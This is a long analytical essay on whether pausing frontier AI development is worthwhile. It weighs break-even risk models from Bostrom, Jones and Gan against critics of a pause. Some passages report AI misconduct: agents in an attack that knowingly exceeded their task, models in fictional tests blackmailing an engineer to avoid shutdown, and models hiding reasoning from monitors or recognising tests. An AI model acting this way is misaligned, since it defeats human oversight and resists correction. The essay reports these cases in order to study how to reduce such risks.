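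In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools and reorganise their work around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it, whatever its source. Governments and companies would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, collect incident reports, and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting AI to a few licensed developers would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. They therefore support much of what close monitoring involves, and object mainly to pauses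 and licences.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports them. An ordinary company locked out an unusual attacker within days, although many of the agents had already stopped for reasons probably unrelated to its defences.

Two parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case have weakened since 2025. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy doesn't stop AI companies from using their own models to speed up research, as Anthropic now does. Resilience also depends on people being able to recover and learn from a failure, which would be impossible after a permanent loss of control. They can still answer that a model would have to defeat many separate defences to cause such a loss. How convincing that answer is depends on how fast models improve compared with the defences.

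In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state legislation that he thought was hurting start-ups. Two months earlier, he had written that predictions of doom had proved wrong because the leading models were performing at similar levels, instead of one advancing rapidly beyond the others to superintelligence.

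That clustering makes it less likely that a single company will dominate the world, but it is weak evidence about whether any of the companies can control its models. A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. The suspicion of capture is more useful for choosing between rules. SB 53 would do little to hold back start-ups, since it exempts nearly all of them. Hassabis's standards body looks more vulnerable to capture, because the leading companies would pay for it and it could eventually keep a rival's model off the market. But without rules, the industry also controls its own oversight, since companies now choose their evaluators and bargain over what those evaluators may publish.

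### Opponents who expect a pause to do harm

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who helped write MIRI's draft agreement) made the most developed case of this kind in the 2023 forum debate. He was unsure whether a short pause would be good or bad, but he worried that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years.

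Barnett drew on the history of other technologies, where some moratoriums ended quickly and others hardened into lasting bans:

| Moratorium | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty then banned tests everywhere except underground |
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Scientists ended it in 1975 after agreeing on safety rules |
| Some consumer genetic tests in the United States, 2013 | The regulator began to allow them again in 2015 |
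| US funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017 and introduced a new review process |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The government planned a three-month stop for older reactors, then decided to close all of them; the last shut down in 2023 |
| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing, various dates | Bans remain in many countries |

The three moratoriums that ended quickly all left behind some procedure for deciding what was safe enough, and people with an interest in resuming the work. AI companies would certainly press for an end to a pause. Germany already had a strong movement against nuclear power, so its three-month stop gave a government under pressure a chance to adopt a policy that many voters had wanted for years. Nobody could calculate the odds for AI from only six examples, which Barnett picked to illustrate two patterns.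 The nuclear test moratorium also shows that a pause can end too soon, because it collapsed before it became a treaty.

Barnett expected an AI pause to last because, if a government demands proof that a model is safe and the main fear is that the model might hide its intentions, developers may be unable to provide that proof for decades. Meanwhile the compute overhang would grow, making it riskier to resume training, so each extension would make the next one easier to justify.

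Keeping such a pause in force would then become steadily harder. Barnett thought that about 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. He said that much computation cost around $1 million even in 2023. The price of computation has historically halved every two or three years, so if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, seven to ten years of ordinary progress would bring the price back down. He concluded that only something like a worldwide police state could maintain the pause for more than a few decades. He also noted that people would lose cures and prosperity in the meantime, a loss that Nick Bostrom has tried to measure.

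A commenter replied that countries would almost certainly rather give up a pause than accept totalitarian rule. If so, an unenforceable pause would fail long before it produced a police state. Barnett reasonably fears both that a pause would be too hard to keep and that it would be too hard to end, but the more likely one problem is, the less likely the other becomes. An automatic expiry date would make a pause easier to end, though Germany's example shows that a short planned term does not guarantee it will end on time.

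Evidence could also change Barnett's conclusion. He agreed that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, but in 2023 he thought the behaviour of real systems gave little support to the arguments for expecting one. He was encouraged that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. But many agents in the July attack recognised that they were exceeding their task and carried on, so a model can evidently understand a rule and still break it.

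Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause would harm safety research. She considers alignment work almost inseparable from capabilities work, and says that alignment research was poor in the years when researchers had no capable models to study. How much researchers could learn during a pause today is a separate question. She also fears that enforcing a pause would lead to tyranny. One reader complained that she had attacked a temporary stop by a few countries, when supporters wanted a stopgap until stronger international regulation, which Belrose herself favoured, was ready. She saw no real difference between the temporary stop and the stopgap.

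Belrose and Barnett oppose a pause more than they oppose rules. Barnett was sympathetic to requiring licences to deploy powerful AI and to making AI companies carry liability insurance, which would cost a company more if its models looked dangerous.

The economist John Cochrane goes further. According to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, he would rely on the rule of law, competition and stronger democratic institutions, and deal with problems when they appear. A reader who admires Cochrane agreed that governments would regulate AI badly but favoured an international pause, because stopping training would take officials less technical skill than supervising it.

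That reply works for a simple, temporary stop, but less well for a halt like MIRI's, which would need very competent officials to run its chip registry, inspections and lists of forbidden research for decades. So doubts about government weigh more heavily against a long pause than a short one. They also count against waiting until a crisis to write the rules, since officials are unlikely to regulate better when they are frightened.

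## How much risk would justify a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. If a superintelligence could save them, each month of delay would mean about five million preventable deaths, and a pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh them. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe above which a given delay does more good than harm, under stated assumptions. It depends on how long the delay lasts, how much it reduces the risk, and whether future generations count.

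### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) first compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and if that chance never rose, people could expect to live another 1,400 years.

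If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without one. Launching gives them more expected years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be about 33 percent.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. Throughout the paper he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive now. He has said that this is one part of a sensible view and not his considered judgement.

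Comparing building superintelligence now with never building it is of little help in judging a pause, because almost nobody wants to give it up for good. On Bostrom's reading, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would build it eventually.

### When waiting pays

Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent). The probability that a launch today would kill everyone is p, and he assumes that safety research shrinks p at a rate r per year.

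Waiting has one cost and two benefits, which we can measure as shares of a 1,400-year life. Some people die before the launch and lose the long life it would probably have given them, which costs m₀(1 − p) a year. The others get some extra ordinary life first, worth m₁ a year. The launch also becomes safer, which is worth rp a year. Waiting pays as long as

rp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

Delay is worthwhile as long as the probability of catastrophe falls faster than the loss from waiting grows. The following example uses Bostrom's figures, though he doesn't work it out himself. At a risk of 20 percent, the loss from waiting is 2.5 × 0.8, or 2 percentage points a year, minus 0.07 for the extra year of ordinary life. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 2 points, to 18 percent.

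As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it. The best moment to launch comes when p has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, that is 18.6 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for a range of cases:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
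| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Under the formula, the optimal wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. Very fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch, while very slow progress lowers it too little to justify waiting. With no progress at all, launching at once is the better choice even at a risk of 80 percent, because a one-in-five chance of 1,400 years of life is worth more than 40 years.

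Some of these results are fairly stable. If the risk starts at 50 percent and is expected to fall by a tenth a year, the best wait is between about seven and eleven years, whether or not Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent, assumes life after the launch is twice as good, or allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Others change completely. If the risk is 50 percent and safety makes no progress, the 3 percent discount alone changes the advice from launching now to never launching.

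### What a pause of fixed length has to achieve

Most proposals for a pause specify its length, so we can reverse the calculation and ask how high the risk must be for a pause of that length to be worthwhile. The thresholds below follow from Bostrom's formula and figures, but he doesn't state them himself.

| Length of delay | Break-even risk if the delay removes all the danger | Break-even risk if it removes half |
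|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1 year | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 5 years | 11% | 20% |
| 10 years | 21.5% | 35% |
| 20 years | 38% | 55% |

In the ten-year case, with 2.5 percent of people dying each year, 22 percent of those alive today would die before the launch. The other 78 percent would get the long life for certain. Everyone would also have up to ten years of ordinary life, which lowers the break-even risk by a little over half a percentage point, to about 21.5 percent.

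A small reduction in risk is enough to justify a short pause. On these figures, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a little over a quarter of a percentage point, even if it delayed superintelligence by the full six weeks. The actual delay is probably shorter, because other companies are still training models.

The thresholds also vary by person. For someone with ten years left to live, a ten-year halt that removed all the danger would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 63 percent. For someone with sixty years left, the figure is about 15 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a government that gave extra weight to the worst off should wait less. This assumes that the poor would receive the treatments, which is far from certain.

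### Too many early deaths

One of Bostrom's simplifications makes short delays look much deadlier than they are. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but implies 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of humanity. The two totals differ because real death rates rise with age. Much of the world's population is young, and most of those people will die decades from now.

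At the present death rate, roughly 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt, whereas Bostrom's formula implies nearly 1.8 billion deaths. Using the present rate instead of the formula lowers the break-even risk for a ten-year halt that removed all the danger from about 22 percent to 7 percent. For a six-month pause, it lowers the break-even risk from 1.2 percent to about 0.35 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, another year of delay would need to cut the risk by only about half a percentage point.

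This correction matters a lot in realistic cases. Suppose the starting risk is 10 percent, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, and a five-year halt would cut it to 5 percent. The halt isn't worthwhile with Bostrom's death rate, which requires a starting risk of 20 percent, but it is with the present death rate, which requires only about 7 percent. The correction matters less for halts of several decades, since today's young people would grow old during them.

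### Going fast, then pausing

Until the system that people will eventually launch exists, safety researchers have to study weaker ones. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they can examine the system directly and use it to help with their work, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent a year for the next twelve months, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

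At these rates, a 20 percent risk would fall to about 14 percent within four months and to about 10.5 percent after 1.3 years. Bostrom finds that it is best to launch at that point, because later progress is too slow to justify waiting. The best pause is about four months if the starting risk is 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

If the system is still five years away and people can speed up its development, they often should. Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent and safety research done before the system exists removes a tenth of the risk each year. The best course is then to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a pause in frontier training today would come at the wrong time. Gan agrees that doing safety research first is not necessarily best,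 because stronger models can make that research more productive, but adds that waiting for them leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected.

That qualification is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice. In his calculations, the system can kill everyone only after people launch it, so they can study it for as long as they like first. But a system can do harm before anyone launches it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A company that hurried to build a superintelligence and then held it back for a year would need to keep it contained while using it for research. Even a 5 percent chance of escape during the pause would cancel most of the gain from reducing the risk from 14 percent to 10.5 percent, along with some of the gain from the first four months.

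Bostrom also calculates how tests would change the best policy. He assumes that a system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, and that researchers test it again each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. Good results then justify launching earlier, and bad results justify waiting longer. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. These findings support a conditional pause, as long as dangerous systems don't learn to recognise the tests and pass them.

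### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He shares the worry that a premature pause would use up political support, and adds that an exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military projects. Incomplete rules might slow useful products without restricting the dangerous work.

Like Matthew Barnett, he fears that a pause might never end, and he adds another way this could happen. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may be content to wait another few decades. By then, healthy new leaders may have replaced them and have the same reason to wait.

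Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority, and it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But leads currently last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more risk of militarisation and bureaucracy. An international ban could avoid some of these problems if it also covered military projects, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. He also sees some room for a short, fixed-term agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

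One supporter of a pause answered that many items on Bostrom's list describe a pause that fails, which is no argument against one that works. That is true, but governments can only attempt a pause, so they have to allow for the chance that it fails. If a ten-year halt has an even chance of removing all the danger and otherwise removes none, its break-even risk is the 35 percent in the table above, provided that the whole ten-year delay happens either way. If the halt collapsed early, the delay would do less harm.

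### Counting future people

The impersonal view counts all possible future people as well as those alive now, so extinction would also mean the loss of everyone who might have lived later. On this view, even hundreds of millions of deaths during a delay matter little compared with that loss. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before a superintelligence can help prevent it.

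Suppose, for illustration, that this background risk is 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 percent over ten years. A ten-year halt that removed all the danger from AI would then be worthwhile at any AI risk above about 1 percent, compared with about 22 percent on Bostrom's person-affecting figures. For a six-month pause, the threshold is 0.05 percent. If AI risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, when the risk would be just under 1 percent. On the person-affecting view, the best wait is eight months.

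The result depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk were 1 percent a year, the threshold for the ten-year halt would be nearly 10 percent. Models already in use could also raise the background risk during a pause.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. This fits the figures above if safety research is slow. When research removes only 3 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 3 percent. Binder also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk than is good for humanity.

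Liron Shapira, the podcast host who welcomed the ban on Claude Fable, used the impersonal view to argue for a long pause. He compared building superintelligence by 2034 with waiting until 2100, and chose numbers that he thought optimists could accept:

| | Superintelligence by 2034 | Superintelligence by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes well | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes well | $10²⁶ | $10²⁶ minus $10²⁴ |
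| Value if it goes badly | −$10¹⁸ | −$10¹⁸ |
| Expected value | $5 × 10²⁵ | about $7 × 10²⁵ |

The value of success is roughly the yearly output of a trillion Earths, and the loss from failure is a trillion future lives, valued at a million dollars each. Shapira subtracted 1 percent from the value of success in 2100 for the deaths and suffering during the extra 66 years. The delay would therefore be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success only from 50 percent to 50.5 percent.

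Shapira doubted that any reasonable choice of numbers would reverse his conclusion, but Bostrom's numbers reverse it. With a 50 percent chance of success in 2034 and Bostrom's death rate, people alive then could expect about 700 more years of life. Waiting until 2100 for a 70 percent chance would reduce that to about 220 years, because four-fifths of them would die before then.

A reader also pointed out that Shapira had ignored the chance that civilisation permanently collapses without more advanced AI. The objection is fair, but that risk would have to be about 0.5 percent a year to cancel the benefit of the delay. His assumption that 66 years of research would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points is at least as important, and he offers no evidence for it.

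### Whether people care only about the living

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is about its person-affecting view. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned from the person-affecting view, they would have gambled humanity's whole future on slim chances of immortality.

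Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to weighing all possible future people, since they spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate. Another defender of the view cited a survey in which participants, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and the distinction greatly affects the results.

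One reader of the paper tested a position between the two views, in which people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and is expected to fall by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about their own life should, by Bostrom's formula, wait eight months and launch at 18.6 percent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected years can wait nearly eleven years, by which time the risk is about 6 percent. Bostrom's best launch date is therefore not very precise, because people alive today lose surprisingly little life expectancy by waiting far longer, and the wait makes everyone's future much safer.

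### Other replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He also fears that policymakers will use Bostrom's paper as a guide and ignore its stated limits. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself.

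Another reader, in *Bostrom's Footnote 21 seems innocuous*, objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says that his risk figure could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people to give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each would pass his first test, because people would live an average of 42 more years instead of 40. Bostrom answered in *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"* that he had meant only to illustrate how life expectancy changes, and that his later calculations take more into account. The reader replied that those calculations still justify very high risks. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the recommendation is to launch at 32 percent.

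The two cases differ morally because everyone in Bostrom's case faces the same odds. An average of life-years can't reflect this difference, and it can't include a rule against killing people who never agreed to the gamble. Someone who believes in such a rule may accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still reject his advice.

Several readers thought that Bostrom had left out other ways to save lives. If ordinary medical research, or narrow AI that a pause would still allow, could slow ageing within a few decades, many people alive today could wait for a safer launch. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer delay. In the scenario where a system is ready now and the risk is 80 percent, the best pause grows from 6 years to 18 if the death rate drops at once to that of a healthy 20-year-old. But he does not estimate how likely such progress is, so his main results treat superintelligence as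 almost the only way to escape ageing. Other readers pointed out that a badly aligned superintelligence, or a well-aligned one controlled by a tyrant, might do worse things to people than kill them, and that counting those outcomes would lower the break-even risk.

### Growth, long life and money

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used a different method to reach a similar result, that people should accept much larger risks from AI if it lowers death rates as well as raising growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and calculated how much risk people should accept. In another version, which Bostrom summarises, AI carries a constant risk each year and a planner chooses how long to run it. The acceptable risk depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people.

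The risk worth accepting depends on whether AI makes people richer or extends their lives, as a rough calculation with figures from *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) shows. Jones values an average American's remaining 40 years at 180 times their yearly consumption, so each year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption. Under his formula for the value of wealth, even unlimited wealth would raise this only to 5.5. People should therefore accept at most an 18 percent risk of death (1 − 4.5/5.5) in return for unlimited wealth. But if AI doubled their remaining years and left their income unchanged, they should accept up to 50 percent.

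The case for taking large risks depends mainly on the assumption that superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk for a ten-year halt would be about 7 percent by Bostrom's formula instead of 22 percent, even with the high death rate he assumes.

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes AI will be developed and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. In his baseline case, AI poses a 1 percent risk of extinction, which arises only once, after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of the total risk, and each further increase in spending would remove less. Each year, people in the model choose how much to consume and how much to spend on safety, and they care only about their own lives.

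The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of national income on safety every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the extinction risk is only 0.5 percent. These amounts are enormous, but American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average yearly income of about $85,000. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of their national income to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

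Since nobody knows the true figures, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk between 0 and 2 percent and used a wide range of assumptions about how well safety spending works. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of national income. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Giving future people the same total weight as the present population raised the average to 18.4 percent.

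Jones's percentages are for spending, which need not delay anything, so they can't be used to work out how long a pause should be. But his value of life can be used to estimate roughly what a pause would be worth. If a one-year pause lowered extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about 12 percent of a year's income. A government could weigh that against the economic growth lost to the pause, but would have to count the delayed cures separately.

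### When the risk has to be high

If only people alive now count and superintelligence would give them very long lives, it is roughly true that a long halt is right only when the risk of extinction is high. On Bostrom's figures, a twenty-year halt that halved the risk would then be justified only if the risk without it were at least 55 percent. Lower death rates in the early years would reduce this threshold, but the risk would still have to be considerable.

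A short pause can be justified even when the risk of extinction is not high. A six-month pause that removed most of the danger would be worthwhile at a risk of about 1 percent, which few people would call high. The risk also need not be high for anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a twenty-year halt could cut it to 4 percent should reject the halt if they count only people alive today, but support it if they count everyone who might ever live and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year.

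A high risk isn't always enough to justify a delay. If waiting would not make the launch any safer, Bostrom's formula favours launching immediately even at an 80 percent risk, while a person who discounts the future might prefer never to launch, and neither position supports a temporary pause. Two people who both put the risk at 20 percent can also disagree about waiting another year if one expects the delay to lower the risk by 3 percentage points and the other by a tenth of a point.

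## Whether extra time makes AI safer

How much a delay lowers the risk depends mainly on safety productivity, the amount by which a month of safety research lowers later hazard. Amodei expects an extra year or two to lower the risk a great deal. But if safety research achieves nothing, even a high risk doesn't favour a pause, because existing models stay in use for longer and the next one is as dangerous as it would have been without the pause.

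Gan estimates how much a slowdown would raise the probability of catastrophe if research achieved nothing. If minimum compute shares for customers and safety, like those the AI Futures Project proposes, stretched the takeoff period from 18 months to 30, the probability would rise by 5.4 percentage points. A 21-month lag on the models that companies use for research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

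Extra time could also let governments strengthen their defences, and Amodei wants the public to have longer to debate how people use AI. But most supporters of a pause are counting on progress in safety research.

### How much safety a year has to produce

At full speed, the company in Gan's model gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

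A regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling and that no model will arrive more than a year late. Gan sets the ceiling at about 5 percent a month for three companies combined. Without any safety knowledge, the last model of the takeoff period would have a hazard 57 times the ceiling, and catastrophe would be about 94 percent likely within a month of use.

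Reducing a hazard 57-fold takes 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is about 57. With 5 percent of compute, safety researchers need about eight months for each halving. With all the compute, they work only 2.7 times as fast because returns diminish, so each halving still takes 2.9 months. The 5.8 halvings therefore take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months: 18 months of development at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay.

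That seems comfortable, but the company also has to develop the models, and the research may be less productive than Gan assumes. At 57 percent of the assumed productivity, the minimum grows from 17 months to 30, and below 57 percent no rule can satisfy both promises.

### Learning first, developing afterwards

Gan proposes that the company do safety research first, spending all its compute on it for a year while it stops improving its models. He assumes that compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year the company has four times as much. It can then develop new models at the original pace, each a year late, with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50, and spend the other 87.5 percent on safety.

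| Safety productivity, compared with Gan's main assumption | What the regulator can promise |
|---|---|
| Below 57% | No rule keeps both the ceiling and the deadline |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown |
| 69% | Learning first keeps both, and leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe |
| 100% | The same plan leaves 2%; a cheaper version leaves 8% |

The plan greatly reduces the risk, since the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent even with the full assumed productivity. But customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts their loss at only 13 percent of the value of five years' service, because far better service follows. A real company would struggle to survive that long without sales, let alone quadruple its compute every year. The version with a smaller loss for customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research and then leaves them about 39 percent of the compute. They lose 4.1 percent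 of the five-year value, but about half of the value over the first two years.

The plan also relies on early knowledge remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge does not apply to them, even the full assumed productivity is not enough to keep both promises.

The best time to pause depends partly on how much stronger models help safety research. In Gan's main case, a year-long pause for safety research at the start of the takeoff period lowers the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent, and no later start does better. If stronger models make research three times as productive and half of early knowledge fades, the best pause begins after about nine months. It leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, so waiting gains little. But three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and a pause that begins after about month 17,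 including a conditional pause triggered that late, raises the risk because the model already in use is so dangerous.

### Whose compute should go to safety

Safety researchers can also get more compute without a pause. In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Only taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In his main case, the resulting reduction in hazard is about 25 percent larger than when the same amount of compute comes from customers. The slower development also makes customers wait longer for better models.

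Whose compute can be cut with the least loss depends on whether customers can use the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period. If customers could then use more than about 64 percent of all compute, they would benefit from the period ending early, so they should be the ones to give some up now. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too.

Suppose customers are willing to lose the equivalent of about two months' service. The best plan that takes compute only from them starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to the usual 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, this plan lowers it to 51 percent, and if it is 25 percent, the same plan lowers it to 14 percent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one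 further percentage point in either case.

In the model, at least, a government could therefore reduce the risk considerably without delaying anything. That makes a pause less urgent for someone who starts with a risk estimate of 25 percent, but the remaining 14 percent is still very high. With the same assumed productivity, the cheaper version of learning first lowers a 75 percent risk to 8 percent, and it costs customers about eleven times as much as the plan that lowers it to 51 percent.

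Real companies may differ from this example. Anthropic's securities filing implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent, taking a little compute from it causes so little delay that it becomes the better source. But the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be lower.

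### Where the numbers come from

These results all depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is, not a measurement of it. Gan takes the length of the takeoff period, the 75 percent risk and the year of permitted delay from the AI Futures Project, whose members chose them as rough judgements. He bases safety productivity on another of their judgements, that strict regulation could lower the risk from 75 percent to 40. He treats that regulation as a year's pause at the start and calculates how productive research would have to be to lower the risk that much. A month of research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because the model assumes that a pause would work, its results can't be used as evidence that one would.

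Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how productive safety research is. Assuming a starting risk of 10 percent and ignoring the small hazard of waiting, six weeks of research, the length of Anthropic's postponement, would lower the risk by about 1.1 percentage points at Gan's assumed productivity. At a quarter of that productivity, the reduction would be 0.28 points, roughly the break-even value for a six-week delay on Bostrom's figures. So a short delay can be worthwhile even if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, provided every company benefits from what the researchers learn.

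### Alignment methods that carried over, and some that did not

The best available evidence comes from attempts to fix known faults. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this.

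Kutasov and colleagues first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like the tests. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material, to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas so similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. They consider this kind of training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

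Another method generalised much better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives thoughtful advice but takes no actions. Misbehaviour on the original tests again fell to about 1 percent, with one twenty-eighth as much training material, and the model also did better in the broader audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

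These results suggest that safety productivity is well above zero for faults researchers can already see and measure. It also seems to depend heavily on having the right idea, which makes it hard to predict what another six months would achieve.

Results from training on documents are mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents about its intended values can change what it learns from later alignment training. Two models with identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of such documents tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems, and did not extend to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, had found that their improvements survived later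 reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models and documents, so both findings could be right, but a company that copied a rival's method during a pause might not get the same result.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also writes that researchers catch a lot of misbehaviour by reading what a model writes as it reasons, but that this method is becoming less useful because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. Losses like these would make Gan's plan fail, because researchers would have to replace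 old methods as well as add new ones.

### Whether safety research is keeping up

Extra time is less useful if capabilities advance faster than safety research. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. By Gan's figures, 18 months of safety research at the usual share of compute would leave the last model with about 21 percent of its unprotected hazard. If development took half as long, nine months, and safety research went no faster, about 46 percent would remain.

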